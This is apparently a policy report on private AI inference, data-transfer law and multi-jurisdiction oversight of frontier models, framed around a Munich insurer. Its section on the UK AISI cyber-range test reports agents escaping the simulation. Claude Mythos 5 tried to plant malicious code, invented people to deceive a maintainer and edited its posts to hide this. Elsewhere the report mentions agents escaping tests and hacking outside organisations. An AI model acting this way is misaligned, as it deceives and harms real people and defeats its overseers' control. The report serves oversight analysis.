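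The Munich agent may slow down more than the best measured cases. Asad and Grunseid found some of the largest slowdowns when models read long prompts and wrote short answers, and a claims agent often reads 20,000 tokens or more to produce a single tool call. Reusing earlier calculations should help by leaving the model little new text to read. A well-run service should still slow down by less than 10%, the surcharge Anthropic adds for US-only inference. The measurements exclude attestation and start-up time, which matters more if the agent often connects to new machines.

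Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because the provider would compute on encrypted text and only the insurer would hold a key, but it is still far too slow. *THOR* (Moon et al., 2025) took about ten minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with only 110 million parameters. *Cachemir* (Yu et al., 2026) cut the time for Llama-3-8B to under 100 seconds per output token. At 100 seconds per token, a 200-token tool call would take more than five and a half hours, and the 40 calls in a claim would take about nine days. Frontier models are also much larger than Llama-3-8B.

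### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, several research groups broke hardware protections by attaching a device between a server's processor and its memory. In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester and colleagues used about $50 worth of parts to defeat Intel and AMD protections on servers with DDR4, an older kind of memory. An attacker would need brief physical access to the server, which a data-centre technician or someone in the supply chain might have.

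Chuang and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, extended this kind of attack to current servers with DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. On Intel servers, they extracted the processors' attestation keys, which an attacker can use to make an unprotected machine look protected. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys from software running inside the sealed machine. They also showed that a stolen Intel key undermines the attestation of Nvidia's confidential GPUs, which depends on the processor beside them. The attack requires physical access and full control of the server's operating system.

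Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to prevent such physical attacks. This position is consistent, but it limits what a customer can conclude from an attestation. The protection is good against a curious employee who logs in remotely or a hacker who takes over the operating system, but much weaker against the building's owner or a government that can send someone inside. The machine's location therefore matters again, because the customer has to ask who can physically reach it.

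Apple supplements the chips' protections with a hardware ledger, which makes it harder to slip in a doctored server, and with inspection of the software outside the sealed machine. These precautions reduce the risk, but customers still have to trust Google to keep its buildings secure.

### What an observer can learn from encrypted traffic

Another weakness can be exploited without access to the server. When a service streams a reply a few words at a time, encryption hides the words, but an observer on the network, such as an internet provider, can still see the size and timing of each data packet. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained software to recognise from these patterns whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, such as money laundering.

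"Whisper Leak" tested whether software could identify a conversation's topic from the size and timing of encrypted traffic from 28 models. The software could not read the prompts or replies, but it often distinguished the topic almost perfectly. The paper estimates that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, the software could find 5–20% of the relevant conversations for many models without any false alarms. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random padding to streamed replies, which hides the true sizes.

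Protecting the GPU's memory does not prevent this, because the patterns appear in network traffic. The Munich insurer can avoid most of the problem more easily than a chatbot user can. No one needs to read the agent's replies as they are generated, so its software can request each reply in one piece. An observer could still count the calls and estimate each reply's length.

### The failures of November 2026

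The most damaging recent failures came from misconfigured software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign by the security researcher HD Moore, who put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited to see whether anyone used them. Afterwards OpenRouter, which routes requests among providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala.

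The Phala server that intruders breached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, although Phala advertises the privacy of its service as "a property of the build, not a promise". The intruders had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the sealed machines. According to Miller, the hardware should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly, and an open-source developer had reported similar problems before.

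At NEAR AI, another provider of private inference, the flaw was in the software inside the sealed machine. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second flaw to reach an administrative function from outside and ran malicious code inside the machine, because NEAR AI had not protected that function with a password. The hardware worked as intended. Reviewers at the company teemoon had noted the missing password in August but had not recognised how an attacker could use it.

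A third case concerned Venice, which resells such services. A researcher found that someone inside the company, or a hacker who took over its servers, could substitute an encryption key and read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these providers share. An attestation can prove which code is running, but the insurer also needs evidence that competent people have examined it.

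### What an attestation shows about location

An attestation normally identifies a chip and its software, but not the country they are in. The insurer could therefore verify that the provider runs approved software without knowing which country's police could seize the server. After the move to Google Cloud, a developer asked on Apple's forum, in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, what users can verify about where Apple processed a request and whether apps for regulated industries can rely on a particular region.

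A hardware ledger can help if it records each machine's location and an independent inspector confirms the entry. A signature from a listed machine is then evidence of where it is. But the location comes from the inspector's record rather than from the chip, so it could be wrong if someone has since moved the machine. For a firm commitment to processing in the EU, the insurer still needs a contract that names the region and allows audits.

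### How far European law gives credit

In its *Recommendations 01/2020*, finalised in June 2021, the EDPB considered when technical measures can make up for weak legal protection abroad. It said encrypted storage can be enough if only the exporter, or someone it trusts in the EEA or a country with adequate protection, holds the keys. For cloud services that need readable data, it could not envisage an effective technical measure, "considering the current state of the art", if the authorities in the destination country have excessive powers over the provider. It did not rule out that later technology might achieve the purpose "without requiring access in the clear".

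Confidential computing arguably qualifies as such a technology, because the provider no longer needs to see the text. However, the sealed machine still decrypts the text on the provider's premises, using a key held in its memory. The EDPB's standard for encryption takes account of the resources of foreign public authorities, and a state can enter a data centre on its own territory. The physical attacks of 2025 make it hard to argue that a sealed server in Virginia is safe from US intelligence services. The argument is much stronger for a sealed server in Frankfurt, where a US agency could not simply send someone in.

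This question matters little while the EU considers US protection adequate. It would become urgent if Latombe won his appeal on government surveillance, because exporters relying on standard contractual clauses would then need supplementary measures. Confidential computing might be the only such measure that leaves the whole claim file usable. The insurer should not count on regulators accepting it, since the EDPB's recommendations predate the general sale of GPUs with a confidential mode.

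A more ambitious argument is that text the provider cannot read is not personal data for the provider. It draws on the Court of Justice's judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks in the EU, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives them. Much depends on whether the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person.

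The judgment helps the provider up to a point. Deloitte could read the comments but not see who wrote them, while staff at a provider with sealed machines cannot read anything. But the provider's software processes the full medical report, possibly with the claimant's name on it, and the provider may be able to change that software. A court could decide that this gives the provider a reasonable means of identifying her. The EDPB's treatment of encrypted storage also suggests that the legal benefit is limited, since it regards good encryption as a way of making a transfer lawful, not as proof that no transfer took place.

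The judgment does little to reduce the insurer's own duties. The court held that the Board should have told people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, because that duty depends on whether the data were personal for the Board. The Munich insurer knows who the claimant is, so it must still tell her who receives her data and have a legal basis for using her medical report, however well the provider protects the data during processing.

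The European Commission tried to write a similar approach into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would have made the definition of personal data depend on whether the particular organisation holding the information could identify the person. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* says the Commission wanted to take account of the court's case law on pseudonymised data.

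GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* describes a joint opinion in which the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported simpler rules but opposed the proposed definition. Council drafts of 20 February and 21 May 2026 removed the definition. This part of the package was still before the Council in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

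Removing the change to the definition would not reverse the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed keeping the current definition "as interpreted" by the court in its most recent case law. Providers could still rely on the judgment in their defence, but they would have to argue each case without a clear rule in the statute.

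### An order to change the software

A provider that receives an order for an old claim can truthfully answer that it has no readable copy. Investigators might then ask a court to make the provider change its software to keep a readable copy of the next claim. US law on this is unsettled. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government withdrew the request in March after finding another way in, so no higher court decided the question. A section 702 directive can also require a provider's assistance in secret.

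Whether the insurer would notice a change depends on who approves new versions. If its software accepts only fingerprints that the insurer has approved, the altered version fails the check and the agent stops, so the insurer would know that something had changed, though not why. If its software automatically accepts any version that the provider has signed, the provider can obey the order without the insurer noticing.

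Most providers will want automatic approval because they update their software often. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates among the open challenges for private systems. A public log is a sensible compromise. The insurer's software accepts new versions automatically, but only if the provider has published them where outsiders can inspect them. This makes a secret order harder to carry out, because the provider has to publish the altered version. The order could still succeed if the change looked like an ordinary mistake, since reviewers can easily overlook mistakes, as the failures at NEAR AI and Venice show.

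Apple also designs its system so that an attacker cannot single out one user's requests. To read one person's data, someone would have to compromise a much larger part of the system, which would be harder to justify in court and easier to detect. A business API offers less of this protection if the provider knows which account sent each request, because the provider could then send one insurer's claims to an altered machine. Strict checking in Munich would still catch this, unless the attacker had a stolen attestation key.

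A provider may also prefer to withdraw the service. In February 2025, after the British government had reportedly demanded access to encrypted iCloud data, Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to British users. Customers knew about the change but lost the protection. The Munich insurer should decide beforehand whether its agent may ever use ordinary inference when the protected service is unavailable. For medical reports, the agent should by default stop and ask an employee.

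### The Munich insurer's options

The insurer could apply for OpenAI's test, but it should not build its claims department around an alpha product with no published price or release date. For now, confidential computing is more useful for its reserve model. The insurer could rent confidential GPUs in an EU region instead of buying machines, and install an open-weight model there. A model with 120 billion parameters would fit on a single H100.

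This arrangement has a legal advantage over a ready-made private service, because the insurer chooses the software. If the cloud company were ordered to alter that software, it could not do so secretly, because the fingerprint would change and the insurer would withhold the keys. The cloud company could still tamper with the hardware or switch off the machine. Running the machine in Frankfurt makes secret American tampering much harder, and using a European cloud company would also reduce the risk of a shutdown. However, the insurer has to keep the software inside the sealed machine secure, which NEAR AI failed to do.

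If OpenAI's service becomes generally available, the insurer should start with the claims for which secrecy matters most, such as those of diplomats or defence engineers. It should get the list of software fingerprints from a public log, have an independent expert review the code, and configure its own software to reject any machine that fails the fingerprint check. The EDPB's recommendations suggest a contract term in which the importer certifies that it has not deliberately built back doors and that its national law does not require any. The insurer should ask for this term, although a secret order might prevent a provider from disclosing that the certification is no longer true.

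The protection also ends when readable data leave the sealed machine, for example in a query to an outside tool. The insurer should therefore run the tools from Munich and keep the agent's notes there, as it would with an ordinary model abroad.

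## The case that several jurisdictions improve oversight

The choices described so far protect the insurer and its customers, but they also affect how well public authorities can supervise the companies that build the models. Critics of regional services and national rules often call the result fragmentation, meaning that data, deployments or rules are divided among jurisdictions that do not act together. Each of these three kinds of division affects oversight differently.

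If a company divides its data by keeping prompts and logs in separate regions, as the Munich insurer would with EU routing, an investigator may find only part of the evidence in any one place. Customers can divide deployments between owners, for example by using a US provider's service for ordinary claims and an open-weight model in Munich for diplomats. Fewer users then lose their agents if one owner stops its service, but nobody can monitor or repair every copy. When governments divide rulemaking by each setting up an authority, several authorities can question, test or fine the same developer.

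Several jurisdictions can apply their own rules to the same model without requiring anyone to move data or machines. For example, the European Commission and the attorney general of Illinois can both demand answers from a company in San Francisco about a model running in Virginia. The best arguments for involving several jurisdictions support separate rules, but give little support to local servers.

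### What a second regulator adds

A regulator can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. The companies it supervises may win over its leaders, or its government may cut its budget or forbid it to act. The FTC's loss of independence and the neglect of the US bulk-data rule are recent examples.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. The National Law Review notes that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act anyway days later. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, quotes her argument that New York and California were creating a common standard while "the federal government lags behind". Congress could still override the state laws, but it cannot override the European Commission.

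Several authorities are also less likely than one to overlook a danger. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping public agencies can make government more reliable, as a backup system does for an aircraft. If each authority misses a dangerous fault 30% of the time and they work independently, two will both miss it in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3), and three will all miss it in 2.7%. Most of this gain disappears if they all read the same safety report from the developer, because they will share its omissions. A second authority is therefore most useful when it runs its own tests or asks different questions.

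Governments can also try different rules and copy what works. Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court made this case for the American states in 1932, comparing them to laboratories. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes such an experiment. California and New York mainly require developers to disclose how they manage risks, while Illinois will also require independent auditors to check. If the audits turn out to be useless, the other two states can avoid requiring them.

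Finally, each authority controls access to its own market. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before. Although an EU recall would not remove a model from the United States, a developer that repairs a fault to keep its European customers will often repair it for everyone, because it has little reason to maintain a faulty version.

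### The AI Act's reach

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Whether the laws written for them apply mostly depends on who developed the model or where the company offers it. Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which does not mention servers, covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems under their own authority, such as the Munich insurer.

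The article goes further for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. It also applies to providers and users outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. Suppose the insurer hires a firm in Chicago whose agent estimates repair costs with a model in Virginia, and the firm sends the estimates to Munich. The Act applies even though the agent, the firm and the server are all in the United States. The position is less clear if the Chicago firm wrote its estimate for an American client who then forwarded it to Munich, because the article requires only that the output be used in the EU, while the Act's preamble refers to output that a company intends for use there.

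Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems will not start until December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider of these models must draw up technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, test and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

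The Act has a large gap because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exclusion covers such testing. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research before release.

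The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an escaped agent well. The better reply is that the exclusion ends when the model goes on the market, so it gives much less protection to a developer that tests a model it already sells.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

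The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information. If these are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. Article 93 lets the Commission require safety measures and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

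*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, along with every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. Otherwise, a developer could study the evaluators' questions and adjust the model to pass. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

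The European Commission says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and intends to use its formal powers when they are not enough. In late August, it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

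OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. This is modest evidence that a second authority with legal powers is useful, since the companies had chosen what to include the first time. It is too early to say whether their answers revealed anything new. By mid-October the Commission had announced questions but no compulsory evaluation or fine.

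### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as following the same core template, in which large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
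| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training calculations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

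The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. A developer running 10,000 GPUs, each doing 400 trillion calculations a second, would reach it in about nine and a half months. Illinois shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Whether these laws apply depends mainly on the developer's size and the computing power it used. New York's law is a partial exception because, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". It could therefore cover a model because its server is in New York, even if all its customers are elsewhere. This will rarely matter, because developers large enough to be covered nearly always have customers in New York too.

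The state laws cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. Illinois requires large developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, according to a summary by the Illinois Senate Republicans (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these risks to include those from developing, storing or deploying a model. In New York, an incident report must state whether the developer was using the model internally. A model's escape during testing might therefore fall outside the AI Act but could still lead to a report in New York or Illinois. Huxiu cautions that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin when a developer deploys the model.

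The states share a template, so their laws may miss the same problems. Until 2028, all three will rely largely on what developers write about themselves. Illinois will then require each large developer to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer will be the auditor's client, which creates the same conflict of interest as in financial auditing, but the auditor will still be able to check whether the company does what it promised.

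The fines are small. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $1.5 billion. New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Andrews attributes the softer final law partly to pressure from the technology industry. Such pressure is another reason to have several jurisdictions, since a company that lobbies successfully in one still has to deal with the others. But developers can also ask each legislature to match the mildest existing law, and New York did move closer to California's.

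### What the UK institute found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation. In July 2026 it compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to solve a hacking challenge. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and used versions of the models without the developers' usual filters against cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do.

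In ten runs, agents left the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

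| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares do not predict how the models behave in ordinary use. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by breaking the rules. However, agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

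Anthropic responded that the incident called for wider discussion of how to test more capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 31 August, the company stressed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and said it was analysing the incident in depth. In October, Anthropic judged the model's conduct more harshly, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty".

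AISI was at first unsure whether the model thought its targets were fictional. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. This makes the most reassuring explanation, that the model was only playing along with a simulation, much less plausible.

The test is good evidence that a second authority can find something important, but AISI was not the first to find agents attacking outside systems. OpenAI had disclosed one such incident on 21 July, a week before AISI noticed the misconduct in its own test, and Anthropic reported three on 30 July. AISI added a clear case of sustained deception aimed at real people. Anthropic's search of its past test transcripts could not have found this case, because it did not cover AISI's tests. An earlier AISI study with less alarming results is also useful. *UK AISI Alignment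 Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed sabotage by four models working as assistants on safety research, though two Claude models often refused to help.

More testers can also cause more accidents. The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. The institute admits that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and it plans a review by METR, an independent evaluator. Every authority that tests dangerous models needs similar precautions.

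### Foreign authorities and restricted models

A regulator cannot test a model that the developer will not let it use. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The UK's AISI was testing it by late July. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

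Authorities outside the United States can therefore get such access, but sometimes late. The EU got it about five weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped, but the reports describe a negotiated agreement, and Anthropic had already offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model in the spring. Britain got access sooner with no comparable law. AISI's experience in testing models probably mattered more than legal powers, since developers learn from its results.

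A right to demand access is still useful, because a company can end voluntary cooperation when the findings become embarrassing. The Commission would first have to show that the restricted model is on the EU market. Anthropic would struggle to deny this for its Mythos models, because by November some European customers could use them through Amazon or Microsoft. The argument would be harder to make for a model that a developer used only inside its American offices.

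None of these authorities needed a local server. AISI ran its agents on its own research systems with the developers' cooperation, ENISA negotiated with Anthropic, and the AI Office wrote to companies on three continents. Data protection authorities acted against DeepSeek while it stored its data in China. If the Munich insurer moved its agent from Virginia to Frankfurt, the AI Office's right to examine the model would not change.

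A local server could matter in a narrower case. If a provider had machines in Frankfurt but no other assets in Europe and ignored every fine, German authorities could still seize the machines and stop the service there, even if they couldn't read the weights. Inspectors with a right to examine the hosting infrastructure could also visit a building in Frankfurt more easily than one in Virginia. No regulator has yet shown that it needed these practical advantages to supervise a frontier model.

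### Whether small regulators can use their rights

An authority with too few experts can make little use of its legal powers. Before the AI Office's new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. With more than 30 companies under questioning, that is about 1.3 people per company, while a single developer may employ hundreds of specialists. Christoph adds that few independent experts are qualified to test frontier models. He cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

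Countries also differ in bargaining power. A developer will go to some trouble to keep its customers in the EU, which has about 450 million people. If a country of five million threatened to ban a model, the developer might leave, and the country's hospitals and insurers would lose the service. Small countries can avoid this by acting together, and the AI Act already does so by giving the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Christoph contrasts this with the GDPR, where dividing enforcement among 27 national authorities has slowed it. His comparison supports a few strong authorities on different continents more than many weak ones in the same market.

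A regulator that cannot test a model can still use others' test results. Christoph hopes that EU enforcement will produce findings that authorities elsewhere can build on, and he points to an international network in which the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea are developing common evaluation methods. A small country with a few informed officials and no laboratory could then ask a developer how it had fixed the faults that AISI found.

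However, if ten authorities all rely on one British test, they have only one chance to catch a fault, and a mistake in the test misleads all ten. Smaller regulators would add more if each tested something the others neglect, such as how a model handles the local language or whether its safeguards work with local medical records. They would need access to the model, but far fewer staff than a full evaluation requires.

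## The case that fragmentation weakens oversight

Critics of fragmentation argue that AI misuse and accidents spread easily across borders, while evidence about them often stays within one country. Several authorities may then each hold part of a case without any of them having enough evidence to act. Likewise, a small regulator abroad can learn from a test in London only if someone there is allowed to send it the results.

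Critics argue that fragmentation weakens oversight in five ways. Misuse spread over several regions can look harmless in each one. Privacy law may forbid investigators to send evidence to the experts best able to interpret it. Old models and safeguards may stay in use in some regions, and companies may deploy where the rules are mildest. Reporting one incident to many authorities may also take up the time of scarce safety staff.

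### Misuse that looks harmless in each region

Much misuse consists of ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of tasks, such as translating a text, changing code or creating a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. If that context is in another region's logs and the provider is not allowed to combine logs across regions, a reviewer sees only requests that look innocent.

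Dividing the logs also makes unusual patterns harder to notice. Suppose a provider normally gets about 100 requests a week for a certain kind of political article in each of three regions, with a chance variation of about 10. A campaign adds 15 requests in each region. An increase that large happens by chance about one week in 15, so nobody would investigate it. Across all three regions, the provider normally gets 300 requests, with a chance variation of about 17. The campaign adds 45, an increase that happens by chance only about one week in 200.

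Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 show how widely an operation can be spread. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operators ran in Latin America. The local people they recruited apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and their genuine research made up much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

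No single company saw all of this. OpenAI saw the drafts, editors saw the pitches, and social networks saw the comments. Operators may also divide their work among AI companies. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) found that a group from Russia had used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube.

These cases support the general worry, but the evidence was divided among companies rather than among one provider's regions. OpenAI still caught the operators, partly because they were careless and left more evidence than they had to. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for their superiors, so the accounts contained a description of the campaigns.

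There is no public example of a campaign that escaped detection because a provider kept its regional logs apart. This is weak evidence either way, since an undetected campaign would not be reported. The risk would be greater if a provider assigned accounts to regions by users' apparent location. Both groups reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, so under that system they could have chosen which region held their logs.

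Attackers can also buy access to models through resellers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. As Martin explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the centre largely blamed widely available hacking software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The provider sees a reseller's accounts but not its customers. A reseller could also spread one attacker's requests over accounts in several regions, and the provider would have to compare accounts across those regions to notice the attacker.

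Combining logs would help against resellers but not against attackers who download and run open models, because they create no provider logs. The centre did not blame the rise on divided data or rules. It stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so the victims' basic security may matter more than anything a model provider could find.

### Evidence that cannot reach the experts

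The most detailed research on localisation and security is *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (Swire and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025). It studies "hard" localisation, meaning a ban on sending certain data abroad. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo reviewed earlier publications and read about 200 public comments on the EDPB's draft guidance on transfers. They also went through the 14 groups of security controls in ISO 27002, a widely used international standard for managing information security, and asked how each group would be affected if personal data could not leave the country.

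They concluded that localisation would harm 13 of the 14 groups. The exception was physical security, which is local anyway. Security logs, for example, contain account names, device numbers and internet addresses, which are often personal data under EU law. If an intruder broke into the Munich insurer's agent, a hard ban would stop the provider's specialists in Seattle from reading the Frankfurt logs. Companies would also find it harder to provide support around the clock from different time zones, or to keep a backup abroad in case of war or an earthquake.

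A company could avoid part of the problem by moving its whole security team to Europe. Data from elsewhere could then enter the EU but not leave, which Swire and Kennedy-Mayo call the "black hole effect". Moving the team works only while one jurisdiction bans data exports. If India introduced a ban too, no team could see both the European and the Indian logs.

A companion study, *Risks to cybersecurity from data localization, organized by techniques, tactics and procedures* (Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues, 2024), looked at the methods that attackers and defenders use. Localisation can, for instance, restrict penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Real attackers face no such restriction, so they may come to know the systems better than the defenders do.

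This research identifies likely problems but does not measure them. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo did not compare break-ins in countries with and without localisation, and their count of 13 groups gives a minor inconvenience the same weight as a serious gap. The people who commented on the guidance were not a random sample. A newer edition has since replaced the 2013 standard. Microsoft, which benefits from free data flows, was among the funders. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo acknowledge that a measure can both help and harm security.

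The finding also applies only partly to Europe, because the GDPR allows transfers under safeguards. Even so, in 2021 Portugal's data protection authority applied the transfer rules to order a government agency to stop using a security service from the American company Cloudflare. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo suggest an exception for such cases that would let local staff pass problems they can't solve to experts abroad.

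There is no published case of privacy law keeping evidence about an AI incident from an evaluator. Evaluators may withhold evidence for other reasons. Canada's AI safety institute argues that they should be as open as possible but hold back details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions on biological weapons or ways to get around safeguards. Some of the most useful evidence would therefore not be shared across borders even if no privacy law applied.

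### Old models and lenient places

The narrow choice of models in regions such as the United Arab Emirates shows that old models can stay in use. An old model may be easier to trick into helping with a crime, and the provider has another installation to fix for every extra region when someone finds a flaw. But an old model is usually less capable, so a criminal gains less by tricking it. The provider can also update the filters around a model without replacing the model. Providers do not normally publish comparisons of their safeguards by region, so outsiders cannot tell whether any region has fallen behind.

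The evidence is clearer for downloaded models, because a developer cannot repair or withdraw copies that other people hold. The British warning suggests that attackers exploit this. However, the problem comes from publishing the weights and would exist even under a single global regulator. That regulator could prevent future releases, whereas under divided rules a model can spread everywhere from one permissive country.

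Companies might also run their models wherever the rules are mildest. This gains them little for frontier models, because the main safety laws mostly apply regardless of where the servers are. No frontier developer is known to have moved its servers abroad to avoid a safety rule.

European privacy law offers a closer parallel. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases against it, and many large American technology companies chose Ireland. Critics have long accused the Irish authority of being slow. But it has imposed some of the largest GDPR fines, and low taxes explain Ireland's appeal at least as well as lenient enforcement does.

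### One incident in four countries

A hypothetical accident, with real precedents, shows how these problems could combine. Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

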